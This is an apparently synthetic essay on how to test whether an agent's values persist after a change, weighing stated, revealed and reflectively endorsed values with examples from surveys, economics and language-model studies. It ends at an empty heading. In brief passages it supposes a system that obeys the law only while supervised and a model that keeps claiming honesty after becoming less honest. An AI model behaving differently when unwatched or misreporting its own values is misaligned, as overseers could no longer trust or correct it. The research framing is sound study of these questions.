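# Choosing the baseline when testing whether values persisted: stated, revealed or reflectively endorsed values

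## What a test of value persistence compares

A test of value persistence checks whether an agent's values are the same before and after a change in conditions. Psychologists run such tests on people as they age or live through a crisis. AI researchers run them on language models that are trained further or given an unfamiliar kind of task. The result depends on what the tester counts as the agent's values: what it says, what it chooses, or what it would endorse on reflection.

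Suppose Daniel has said for years that time with his children matters more to him than money. In March he starts a sales job paid on commission, and by autumn he works most Saturdays, though he is free to refuse them. He still says that the children come first. When his sister asks whether he would defend working Saturdays after thinking it through, he says he doesn't know. His values persisted if we go by what he says, but apparently not if we go by how he spends his Saturdays. Nobody, including Daniel, knows yet what his considered view is.

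### Values and the evidence for them

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the theory behind much survey research on values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs, tied to feelings, about desirable goals. In his account, they hold across particular actions and situations and serve as standards for judging them. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. This definition favours finding that values persist, because if a supposed value disappears when the situation changes, a follower of Schwartz can say it was only an attitude to the old situation.

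*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference is just an ordering of two options, which people interpret variously as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement with everything considered. On this account, people construct preferences from their values, so preferences are evidence about values and not the values themselves. A *value profile* is a ranking or weighting of several values that a tester obtains by one method under one condition.

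*Stated values* are those an agent reports when asked. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used such reports from German peace activists, who repeatedly rated ten values between 1999 and 2017 on a scale from −1 (contrary to my values) to 7 (very important). In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare pairs of values in the abstract, from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and justice.

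*Revealed values* are those a tester infers from an agent's choices, taking into account its options and beliefs. If Daniel's employer had made Saturday work compulsory, for example, his sister could infer very little about his values from his working Saturdays. Economists infer people's appetite for risk from the share of risky options they pick in a lottery task. Risk appetite is narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense, but the inference works the same way. Mahajan and colleagues inferred models' values from their choices in 3,000 written dilemmas, in which each action favours some values over others. They counted the choices as wins and losses for the values and used these to rank the values, much as chess federations rank players.

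Words and actions are harder to tell apart in a language model than in Daniel, because the model produces both as text. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) distinguishes the principles a model states in answer to general prompts from the decisions it makes in concrete scenarios. This distinction is workable, though a choice in an imagined dilemma still differs from an action with consequences.

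*Reflectively endorsed values* are those an agent accepts, or would accept, after suitable information and thought. Because "would accept" is a counterfactual, a tester has to specify an *idealization procedure*, the process meant to bring about the acceptance. This procedure can be very modest. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In their second study, a pop-up window then restated the choice and let participants go back. Participants went back to change their answers in under 2% of trials. Keeping an answer after perhaps two seconds of thought has the form of reflective endorsement, but it should not be mistaken for a considered moral view.

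The AI example comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic showed four models the full text of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Mythos Preview opened with "yes" all 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Every endorsement from Mythos Preview also raised the worry that training on the document, or on something like it, had shaped the values the model was using to judge it.

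### The criterion

S, R and E stand for an agent's stated, revealed and endorsed value profiles, and 0 and 1 mark the conditions before and after the change. The change is a *distribution shift*, a machine learning term for a move to conditions unlike those in which the values were formed, trained or first measured. For people, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists possible shifts that Schwartz proposed: societal events such as war, famine or a pandemic, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage or retirement. For a model, the shift may be a round of training or just a new task.

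With X standing for any one of S, R and E, values persist on baseline X if

d(X0, X1) ≤ t(X)

where d is a distance between two profiles and t(X) is the tolerance. For rankings, d might be the average number of places a value moves up or down. The tolerance comes from retesting. The tester measures X several times within one condition, sees how far the profiles scatter when nothing relevant has changed, and counts only a larger distance as a failure to persist.

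Boerstler and colleagues gave the same people the same kidney cases in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. People departed from their own usual answer around 10–18% of the time on controversial cases, compared with less than 1% on the uncontroversial cases in the second study, though these were largely the same people who almost never used the button to go back. A single before-and-after comparison on hard cases would therefore wrongly count many people as having changed their values when they had only answered on a different day.

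Scatter also differs between kinds of evidence, so each baseline needs its own tolerance. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pools 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Its estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, are 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. A correlation of 0.25 between people's scores before and after some event would therefore be alarming in the self-descriptions, but in a behavioural task such as a lottery it is about what one would expect if nobody had changed.

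The noisier the measure, the wider the tolerance, so an agent can pass on revealed values mainly because the tester measured them badly. The tester can fix this by repeating the measurements. If one measurement has random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two measurements of an unchanged agent has standard deviation σ√2, and averaging n independent measurements on each side reduces that to σ√(2/n). Twenty repeats cut the noise by a factor of about four and a half.

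Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this kind of test in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had five language models choose between pairs of countries (which is more democratic, which has better vibes), first as a bare question and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. To see how much answers vary anyway, they also measured the effect of changing only the prompt's wording or the randomness setting for one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, changing the randomness setting in 5%, and changing the writing task in 37%.

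Researchers still have to decide which variation to count as scatter and which as a change of condition, because the formula doesn't specify this. Trhlik and colleagues count differences in wording as scatter and differences in the writing task as changes of condition, which seems reasonable.

### Which evidence, and from which moment

Choosing a baseline means deciding whether to use evidence of stated, revealed or reflectively endorsed values, and which moment's values serve as the reference.

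The second decision is which moment's values to use as the standard. With only two moments, this choice changes how to interpret the distance between them but not its size, because distance is the same in both directions. The same gap is a loss if the earlier values are the standard and may be an improvement if the later ones are. Whether the earlier or the later self should judge is a separate dispute. With more than two moments, the choice also changes the measured distance.

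*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' values at different stages of training. It represents a model's value on a topic as the probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on the issue, and subtracts the figures at one checkpoint from those at another. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on example conversations, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training. A later stage, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better, usually moved values much less. On immigration, the shift was at most 0.11 with one common algorithm and 0.18 with another. A tester could therefore correctly report a large drift by using the raw model as the reference, or a modest one by using the model already trained on example conversations.

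There is also no neutral condition to use as the "before". The bare question, asked without any context, is the usual default, but it was often the outlier in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. The models answered it in a formal, heavily hedged register, and all five ranked richer "Global North" countries higher under it than they did on average across the contexts.

Comparing one kind of evidence from before with another kind from after, such as S0 with R1, does not test persistence, because the two may have differed from the start. A developer might compare a model's questionnaire answers from before release with its conduct in use, or Daniel's sister might compare what he said in February with what he did in October. These are fair ways to check whether someone lived up to their words. But if the agent's choices did not change, so that R1 equals R0, then d(S0, R1) equals d(S0, R0),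 and the tester would be mistaking an old mismatch for drift.

With language models this mismatch is often large. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue they wrote did not reliably follow the values they had just expressed, even when they reasoned explicitly in between. The size of the gap also depends on how the tester asks about stated values. Mahajan and colleagues compared one large Llama model's revealed ranking of values with two versions of its stated ranking. The rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in every abstract comparison, and about 0.7 when it could also answer "equal" or "depends" (1 would mean identical rankings).

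### Conformity and consistency

Conformity is agreement with an outside standard such as a law, a professional code or a developer's specification. In the notation above, it is measured by the distance from X1 to a fixed N that did not come from the agent. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), is one such standard, which describes at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. *Constitutional Adherence* describes a test of conformity to it, in which an investigator model builds scenarios where following the constitution and behaving like a generic well-mannered chatbot lead to different actions. Each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3.

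A high score for persistence can accompany a low score for conformity, and vice versa. A driver who ignored speed limits at twenty and still ignores them at fifty has persistent values that conform poorly to the law. When training brings a model into line with its specification, the model conforms better because its earlier values did not persist. If the developer then rewrites the specification, the conformity score can change even though the model has not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with norms suited to their social role, not with anyone's preferences. A tester who agrees may care more about conformity than persistence, but should not report one as the other.

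An agent is consistent if its answers fit together, or its words fit its choices, at one moment and under the same conditions. How consistent it appears can depend on the method of measurement. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent coherence of models' value profiles varied strongly with how the researchers elicited them. Coherence also doesn't guarantee persistence, since a convert may replace one coherent set of beliefs with another.

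Earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility scores to the choices of 23 models among 500 outcomes and found them highly coherent. Translating or rephrasing the question, or putting unrelated text in front of it, changed them little. Mazeika and colleagues did not test what happens when the model has a different job to do, and the experiments of Trhlik and colleagues began from this gap.

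### Level, order and rate of exchange

Even when the evidence and the moment are settled, "the same values" can mean several things, and the choice of d determines which meaning applies. A *change in level* is a shift in how strongly an agent, or a population on average, holds a value. For example, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that as German adults aged, values such as helpfulness and respect for tradition became more important to them, while success and power became less important. A *change in the order of priorities* is a shift in how an agent ranks values relative to each other. If Daniel rates every value one point higher than last year, his levels have changed but his order of priorities has not.

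Psychologists use "rank-order stability" for the order of *people* on a single value (does Jack still value tradition more than Jane does?) and "ipsative stability" for the order of *values* within one person (does Jack still value tradition more than benevolence?). Whether a person's order of priorities has persisted is therefore a question of ipsative stability, although the term "rank-order stability" may suggest otherwise.

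*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of stability in language models by giving them a standard values questionnaire after short conversations on topics such as chess, grammar and jokes. When the models played Tolkien characters, the order of the characters on each value was slightly more stable across topics for a small Mistral model (0.28) than for the much larger Qwen-72B (0.24). When the models played no character, the order of values within the model was far more stable for Qwen-72B (0.73) than for the Mistral model (0.48). Because the two set-ups differ, this reversal only suggests that the ranking of models depends on the measure. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) compares six models on average level, order of persons and order of values, and the models that look most stable also differ by measure.

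A ranking can also stay stable while the trade-offs behind it change. In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had their five models choose among 50 outcomes, including saved lives, sums of money and an AI avoiding shutdown. The overall ranking barely changed between writing tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would give up for another, varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some outcomes also switched order despite the high correlation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

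## The case for stated values

If Daniel's sister wants to know whether his children still come first, the obvious way to find out is to ask him, and there is a good argument that it is also the best way.

Daniel may work Saturdays because he has come to care more about money, because he is afraid of losing the job, or because his daughter needs braces. These motives look identical from outside. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) make the same point about risk in *How people know their risk preference*: a person may do something dangerous gladly, on an impulse they regret, because they had no alternative, or because long practice has made it easy. The person who acted can usually tell which reason applied, but an observer often can't. This gives people some authority about what they value, although they can still be mistaken or lie.

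Statements are also more general than choices. When Daniel goes to work one Saturday, he settles a conflict between money and family for that day only. He could rank ten values himself in a few minutes. To work out his ranking from his conduct, his sister would have to see him choose between the values in each of the 45 possible pairs, preferably more than once.

The biggest advantage of stated values in a test of persistence is probably that the tester can ask the same question before and after the change. Choices depend on the available options, which a distribution shift usually alters. Someone who moves from Kraków to London faces different jobs, rents and neighbours, so a gap between R0 and R1 may reflect only the new options. S0 and S1, however, are answers to the same items. The tester can also ask about conditions that have not occurred yet. Daniel can say in February what he would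 do if a job took up his weekends, but nobody can watch him do it before March.

### Ten values and a correction

Most of the evidence on people comes from surveys built on Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten kinds: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence here means care for people one is close to, and universalism means care for everyone and for nature. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement share a motive and tend to go together, while opposites such as power and universalism tend to conflict. Researchers often merge the ten into four groups, two of which come up repeatedly below: conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and openness to change (mainly self-direction and stimulation).

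In one common questionnaire, people rate items such as "authority (the right to lead or command)" as guiding principles in their lives. In another, they read short descriptions of a person and mark how much that person is like them.

Some people rate everything highly. The usual correction is to subtract each person's average rating across all items from each of their ratings. *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, by Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, uses this correction throughout. Suppose Maria rates benevolence 6 and power 3, and her average is 5, while Tom rates them 5 and 2, and his average is 4. After the correction, both have +1 for benevolence and −2 for power, so they count as having the same priorities.

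One drawback of the correction is that it removes changes in overall level, so if Daniel lost a little conviction about everything, his corrected scores wouldn't move. Another is that corrected scores average zero, so when the score for one value rises, others have to fall, even if the person cares about those values as much as before.

### Stated values through upheaval

Between 2007 and 2009, Bardi and colleagues surveyed Polish migrants to Britain within three months of their arrival, and then twice more at nine-month intervals. Of the 418 people who started, they analysed the 151 who stayed in Britain and answered every time. They measured rank-order stability, which is how far people kept the same order relative to each other on a single value. Over the 18 months, the correlations ranged from 0.50 for self-direction to 0.69 for security and tradition. On average, self-direction and power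 became more important, and none of the other eight values changed significantly.

The "before" survey took place after the move, so this apparently high persistence may not show how well the migrants' values survived the change of country, language and job. The migrants already differed from people of similar age in Poland at that point. Bardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people pick countries that suit their values, but quick changes in the first few weeks would have produced the same difference.

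The same work also covers English police trainees and university students. Two other studies allow comparison with calmer conditions. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* uses a Dutch panel, and in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start.

| Source | People | Interval | Correlation for the same value |
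|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 151 Polish migrants | 18 months | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Bardi and colleagues | 39 police trainees | 9 months | 0.53 to 0.82, but 0.12 for security |
| Bardi and colleagues | 131 psychology students | 2 years | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 young adults | 4 years, twice | average 0.69, then 0.77 |
| *Individual and generational value change* | 1,599 Dutch people | 12 years | average 0.44 |

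The Dutch figure of 0.44 over twelve years is better than it looks, because the average correlation was only 0.53 after a single year. If nobody's values really changed in that year, noise alone reduced the correlation from 1 to 0.53, and the underlying values would correlate at about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83, over the twelve years. If some people's values did change in the first year, the true figure is lower. The twelve-year correlation also varied by age, averaging 0.34 among millennials and 0.47 among baby boomers, so a tolerance that suits one age group may be wrong for another.

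The police trainees' correlation of 0.12 for security is odd because the group's average for that value hardly changed. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work pulls people in opposite directions, since officers protect public safety but risk their own. Some trainees may have come to value security more and others less, so the changes cancelled out in the average. I wouldn't rely on one correlation from 39 people, but the same pattern appeared on a far larger scale in Ukraine.

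*Nothing Ever Happened?* compares Ukrainians' answers before and during the full-scale Russian invasion. On average, most values in 2024 were close to their pre-war levels. But in a panel that followed the same people, pre-war attitudes poorly predicted wartime attitudes on most questions, and roughly as many people had moved up as down. Some of that movement must be noise, but a stable national average is still weak evidence that any particular person's values persisted.

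Average values do sometimes change. In *Value changes during war* (2025), 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 took a survey several weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and again eight months later. On average, they came to value achievement and freedom of action less, and dominance and the security of society more. Those who felt more personally threatened shifted further towards dominance and away from caring about everyone's welfare.

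Many such changes fade. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the broad groups of values were stable among Australians in the three years before the pandemic. Surveys of 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 that November and December showed that conservation values rose at the onset and slipped back slightly by the end of the year, while openness to change fell and then recovered completely. A tester would therefore have concluded in April that openness had not persisted, and in December that it had. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Korsunava, 2025) likewise reports mostly short-lived changes in a Russian panel surveyed four times between 2020 and 2022.

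Some evidence suggests that these movements are more than a change in how people talk. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, surveyed 187 people in July 2020 and again in November, at the peak of the second wave. Average values stayed flat, but some individuals changed more than others, and those whose conservation values rose reported more behavior in line with those values, such as taking special steps to avoid illness. However, they reported this behavior themselves, in the same survey that measured their new values.

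### Is talk cheap?

Economists have long distrusted stated values because people can state them without giving anything up. Daniel can say that his children come first even if he would never lose a day's commission to stay at home with them. On this view, a tester should trust choices with something at stake. Appetite for risk is a good way to check this view, because researchers have measured it through both statements and choices in very large samples.

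People's statements about their willingness to take risks are far more reliable than behavioural tasks such as lotteries, as the figures from Bagaïni and colleagues showed. They also generally predict real risk-taking better, according to the comparisons that Arslan and colleagues review. To find out why, Arslan and colleagues asked 3,493 people in Germany, who had rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, to explain their answers. People mostly recalled things they had done voluntarily and that had consequences, such as investing money, moving house or changing career. Among those who named an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and only 2% described risks they had avoided. Other people then read the explanations and guessed the ratings. Their guesses had a modest correlation of 0.27 with the real ratings, but they had only a few lines of text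 to go on.

Even when nothing depends on a person's answer, it can summarize conduct that had serious consequences for them. Someone who rates their willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10 may be drawing on a divorce, a failed business and thirty years of motorcycling, while a lottery task captures a handful of choices in an unusual setting. This is a strong reply to the claim that stated answers are uninformative because giving them has no consequences.

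This evidence counts against lotteries more than against years of observed behaviour, so it is a weaker argument for generally preferring what people say to what they do. Bagaïni and colleagues also analysed people's reports of how often they do risky things, and for smoking the reliability was 0.91, well above the 0.61 for self-descriptions. They add that few researchers have tested how well any of these measures predict real outcomes, and they would like more work using objective records such as hospital visits and arrests.

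Reliance on memory is also a problem for tests of persistence. Someone who became cautious last month still remembers thirty years of motorcycling, so their rating may lag behind the change.

### Where asking goes wrong

When something has no market price, such as the flow of water through the Grand Canyon, economists often value it by asking people what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. Its best-known weakness is *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. The usual worry is that people overstate the amount.

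The answers can also be inconsistent. In an early survey, American waterfowl hunters wanted $1,044 on average to give up a season's hunting, but said they would have stopped if the season had cost them $247 more. Standard theory implies that these sums should be close, and many economists blamed the gap on the hypothetical questions. Knetsch and Sinden (1984) then found a similar gap with real money. Half the participants asked to pay $2 to keep a lottery ticket did so, but 76% of those given a ticket free refused to sell it for $2. Some of the inconsistency in stated values therefore comes from how people value things, rather than from the hypothetical questions. Hypothetical bias remains, because people can be inconsistent in both settings and still promise more than they pay.

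A constant bias would do little harm to a test of persistence. If Daniel overstates his devotion to his children by the same amount b both times, and his real devotion is v0 before and v1 after, the measured change is (v1 + b) − (v0 + b), which equals the real change, v1 − v0. If the change of conditions also changes the bias, the measured change no longer equals the real one.

*Social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can easily change in this way. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) note in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* that people regard most values as admirable and so tend to rate nearly all of them as at least somewhat important. Subtracting each person's average rating helps, as does the researchers' own method, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important of five values and so can't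 praise them all. But people can still favour the respectable values under either method. Power came at or near the bottom in every group the researchers studied, and the ratings alone don't show whether people care little about power or dislike admitting that they want it. If Daniel's new colleagues openly admire big earners, he may admit in October to an ambition he already had in February.

Abstract questions also tend to draw out ideals. *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, discusses experiments in which people's judgements matched their professed values better after researchers prompted them to think abstractly. People given no prompt answered like those prompted to think concretely, which suggests that people normally think concretely. If so, a values questionnaire puts people in an unusual frame of mind and records what they endorse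 in it. Some people may knowingly answer about their ideals. In one of the German samples, 10% said they had been thinking about how they would like to be, or not about themselves at all.

One reply from defenders of stated values is to attach consequences to people's answers, by making them pay what they offer or convincing them that the survey will affect a real decision. This works for a park or a river, but it is hard to see how it would work for Daniel's statement that his children come first.

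It is better to ask specific questions and to compare measures of the same kind. Someone's answer to a general question about generosity is a poor guide to whether they will stop for a stranger when late for a lecture, and perhaps nobody should have expected otherwise. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures of risk preference agreed more when they concerned the same area of life and were of the same type. These two similarities accounted for more than half of the variation in agreement that their model could explain, while the reliability of the measures accounted for less than 1% of the total variation.

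But specific questions each cover less, which removes some of the advantage of asking. Daniel's answer to "Would you turn down a Saturday shift worth $300 to take your children swimming?" predicts his Saturdays much better than his answer to "How important is your family?", but it tells the tester very little about anything else. A tester who adds enough such questions has more or less rebuilt the long list of choices that the survey was supposed to replace.

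General questions work better for the values people hold most strongly. Lake and colleagues found that, among 2,875 Australians, the more important a value was to someone, the more stable it was over two years. In earlier work, they compared ratings of tradition with a measure of matching behaviour two years later. The correlation was 0.66 near the top of the range of importance and 0.20 near the bottom. A tester can therefore put more trust in what people say about tradition when it matters a lot to them.

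### When only the words persist

The typical error with this baseline is concluding that someone's values persisted when they have only kept describing them in the same words. Bardi and colleagues point out that values questionnaires contain no items about behaviour, so a person can start doing something far more often while their score for the matching value stays the same. They sensibly separate the two because the same action can express different values in different people. A police officer who loves independence may follow orders all week and pursue independence in a hobby, so it would be wrong to conclude from the officer's work that the value had gone.

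The same separation lets Daniel pass too easily. He gives his family the top rating in both February and October, so the distance between S0 and S1 is zero. He may be as devoted as ever and working to pay for the braces. Or "the children come first" may have become just something he says, as a language model might still describe itself as honest after further training had made it less honest. He might also mean something different by the top rating now. His sister could begin to separate these possibilities by asking what he has recently given up for the children, but she would then be asking about his choices rather than his stated values.

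## The case for values revealed in choices

Daniel's sister could also look at how he spends his time instead of asking him. Each Saturday at work is a day he could have spent with his children, whatever he says about them. Economists have relied on this kind of evidence for most of a century, and they still disagree about what it proves.

### From utility to choices

In the 1870s, economists explained what people buy by the pleasure they get from it, which nobody else can observe. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, their successors in the 1930s and 1940s dropped the pleasure and kept only a ranking of options from better to worse. But the ranking was still in the buyer's head. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices instead and required only that they be consistent, meaning that a person who picks A when B is available should pick B only when A is unavailable.

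Beck (2024) traces the work that followed in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Houthakker showed that, with some further requirements, choices alone imply everything about demand that the ranking had implied. Samuelson had wanted to rid economics of utility, but in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function, which gives each option a numerical score, from a finite list of choices.

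Inferring values from choices suits a test of persistence well. The tester estimates someone's values from their choices before the shift, uses the estimate to predict their choices afterwards, and checks whether the predictions hold.

Some economists treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices. Beck rejects this view, but a tester can use revealed values as the baseline without accepting it. The tester only has to accept that choices are better evidence of values than words are.

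### Why trust choices?

One reason is that making a choice usually requires giving something up, while stating a value or making a plan does not. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) describe a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

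Choices are also how a person's values affect other people. Daniel's children benefit from the Saturdays he spends with them, not from how highly he rates them in a questionnaire. If he gradually stopped coming home but kept giving them the same rating, it would be little comfort to them that his stated values had persisted.

Finally, people's choices can reveal values they don't know they have. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines talking at length about music while a guest looks up his most played tracks and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. He may be sincere but mistaken about his own taste. Testers can also study the choices of toddlers and dogs, who can't fill in a questionnaire.

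Plaut makes a version of this argument about AI in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Researchers often call an AI system aligned if its true goal matches the one its designer intended. Plaut objects that nobody can directly observe a system's true goal, and that it may not have one in any coherent sense. Plaut argues that a wrong goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour, and so proposes defining alignment by observable behaviour alone. Under this definition, a system that acts aligned in a situation is aligned in that situation, and the question becomes whether the behaviour generalizes to others.

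Suppose a company wants a system to maximize paperclip production within the law, but the system has learned only to maximize paperclip production. It may obey the law while people supervise it. The end of supervision is a distribution shift, and the test is whether the system still obeys the law afterwards.

The great advantage of this approach is that researchers can run the experiment. It is also attractive because what language models say often differs from what they choose. But Plaut presents it as a complement to talk of goals, and still sees a significant difference between failing to be safe despite trying and not trying. A single bad outcome may look the same in both cases, a problem that observers of human choices also face.

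### Weight and cost

Suppose a person helps a stranger whenever the weight they put on helping exceeds the inconvenience of the delay. With a weight of 5 and an inconvenience of 2, they stop and help. One day they are late for something important and the inconvenience is 8, so they walk past, although the weight is still 5. If the weight had fallen to 1, they would have walked past even with an inconvenience of 2. An observer who doesn't know how inconvenient the delay is can't tell from the refusal whether the weight has changed.

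Each choice only puts a limit on w. Helping at a cost of 2 means that w is above 2, and refusing at a cost of 8 means that it is at most 8. A constant weight of 5 fits both choices, but so does a fall to 1 or a rise to 7. To find out more, the tester has to bring the cost back to 2. If the person now refuses, the weight must have fallen, because it used to be above 2 and is now at most 2. Trying several costs narrows the range further. For example, someone who helps at 4 and refuses at 6 has a weight somewhere between the two.

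This assumes that the person knows the stranger needs help. If they think the probability of that is only p, they stop when p × w exceeds c. With a weight of 5 and a cost of 2, lowering p from 1 to 0.3 reduces p × w from 5 to 1.5, so the change in belief alone makes them walk past.

Beck uses this dependence on beliefs to argue that preferences can't simply be patterns in choices. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado, someone who infers that he likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what he chooses to eat next.

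*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) offers a partial answer. It accepts that economists must know something about how agents see their options, but argues that a preference can still be a matter of behaviour. On this approach, Sam chose what he took to be avocado. The philosopher Daniel Hausman still calls revealed preference theory completely untenable in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. A tester can leave this dispute open, since both sides accept that choices are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent thought the options were.

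### The hurried seminarians

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports an experiment much like the helping example, with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student had to go to the building next door to record a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim, or on jobs for seminary graduates. The researchers randomly assigned students to be told that they were late, that the next assistant was ready for them, or that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

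Of the 8 students with time to spare, 5 (63%) offered some kind of help, compared with 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The subject of the talk made no statistically significant difference. However, 53% of the students who were about to discuss the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others, so a larger study might well have found an effect.

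Because the assignment was random, the hurried students should have valued helping about as much as the unhurried ones, apart from chance differences. Hearing they were late is also very unlikely to have changed their values within minutes. The study is therefore good evidence that circumstances can lead people with similar values to make very different choices.

Darley and Batson's study is not evidence that any student's values persisted. Darley and Batson watched each student pass the man only once, and they didn't measure values afterwards. They gave the students questionnaires about their religious outlook beforehand, but the answers didn't predict who would stop.

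The hurried students seem to have walked past for different reasons. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some hadn't worked this out when they were near him, so their p in the helping example was low. Others seemed anxious after the encounter and had apparently decided not to stop because the experimenter was relying on them to be on time, which means their c was high.

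Darley and Batson could tell these students apart only by talking to them, which weakens the claim that revealed values require no self-knowledge. Testers often have to ask people what they believed to interpret what they did. Still, "Did you notice that he was ill?" is much easier to answer than "How much do you value helping strangers?"

### What else goes into a choice

The students who hurried on for the experimenter's sake put one person's needs ahead of another's. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticized the assumption that people always pursue their own interests. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, acting on a commitment means choosing an outcome you don't subjectively prefer.

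Suppose Daniel keeps his Saturdays free, either because he enjoys his children's company or because he promised their mother he would, even though he would rather work. If she released him from the promise, he would still stay at home in the first case, but in the second he would go to work. His values would then seem to have changed, even though the only change was that he was no longer bound by the promise.

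In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, Sen also complains that economists expect a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual behaviour. Revealed values capture the last of these. Daniel might keep working Saturdays for years after concluding that it was wrong, and his values would still have persisted on this baseline.

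Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, also attacks the consistency requirement itself. He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives or norms. Suppose Jane never takes the cheapest wine to a dinner party, for fear of looking mean, but otherwise spends as little as possible. From bottles at $10, $20 and $30, she picks the one at $20. When the shop has run out of the $10 wine, she picks the one at $30. She has now chosen each of the two dearer bottles over the other, which breaks Samuelson's rule. Her own rule hasn't changed, but a tester who didn't know it would record a change in her values.

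People also make mistakes. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests, and identify five factors that tend to make the two differ. The first is passive choice, or accepting the default. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined within six months of being hired. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. It seems unlikely that the enrollment method changed how much so many employees valued saving for old age.

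Complexity also matters, as participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional investment funds that a plan offered. A third factor is inexperience. People with a new credit card pay four times as much in fees as people who have had one for years, presumably because they haven't yet learned how to avoid the fees. The fourth is marketing, which helps funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by a factor of ten.

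The last factor, choice over time, can make one person reveal two opposite preferences. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Suppose a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Well in advance, the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so the task looks worth doing. When the time comes, the effort counts as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so the person puts it off. If a tester recorded a choice made in advance before the shift and one made on the spot after it, this person would seem to have changed their mind about the task, even though they weighed present and future the same way both times.

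Moving to a new country or a new job can change several of these factors at once. A tester could borrow two remedies from Beshears and colleagues. The first is to remove the default and make people choose. When one firm required new employees to decide about its savings plan within 30 days, enrolment was between the levels that the two defaults usually produce. The second is to give more weight to the choices of experienced people. This would mean waiting until someone has settled into the new conditions, but a longer wait also gives the person's values more time to change.

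### Choices that haven't happened yet

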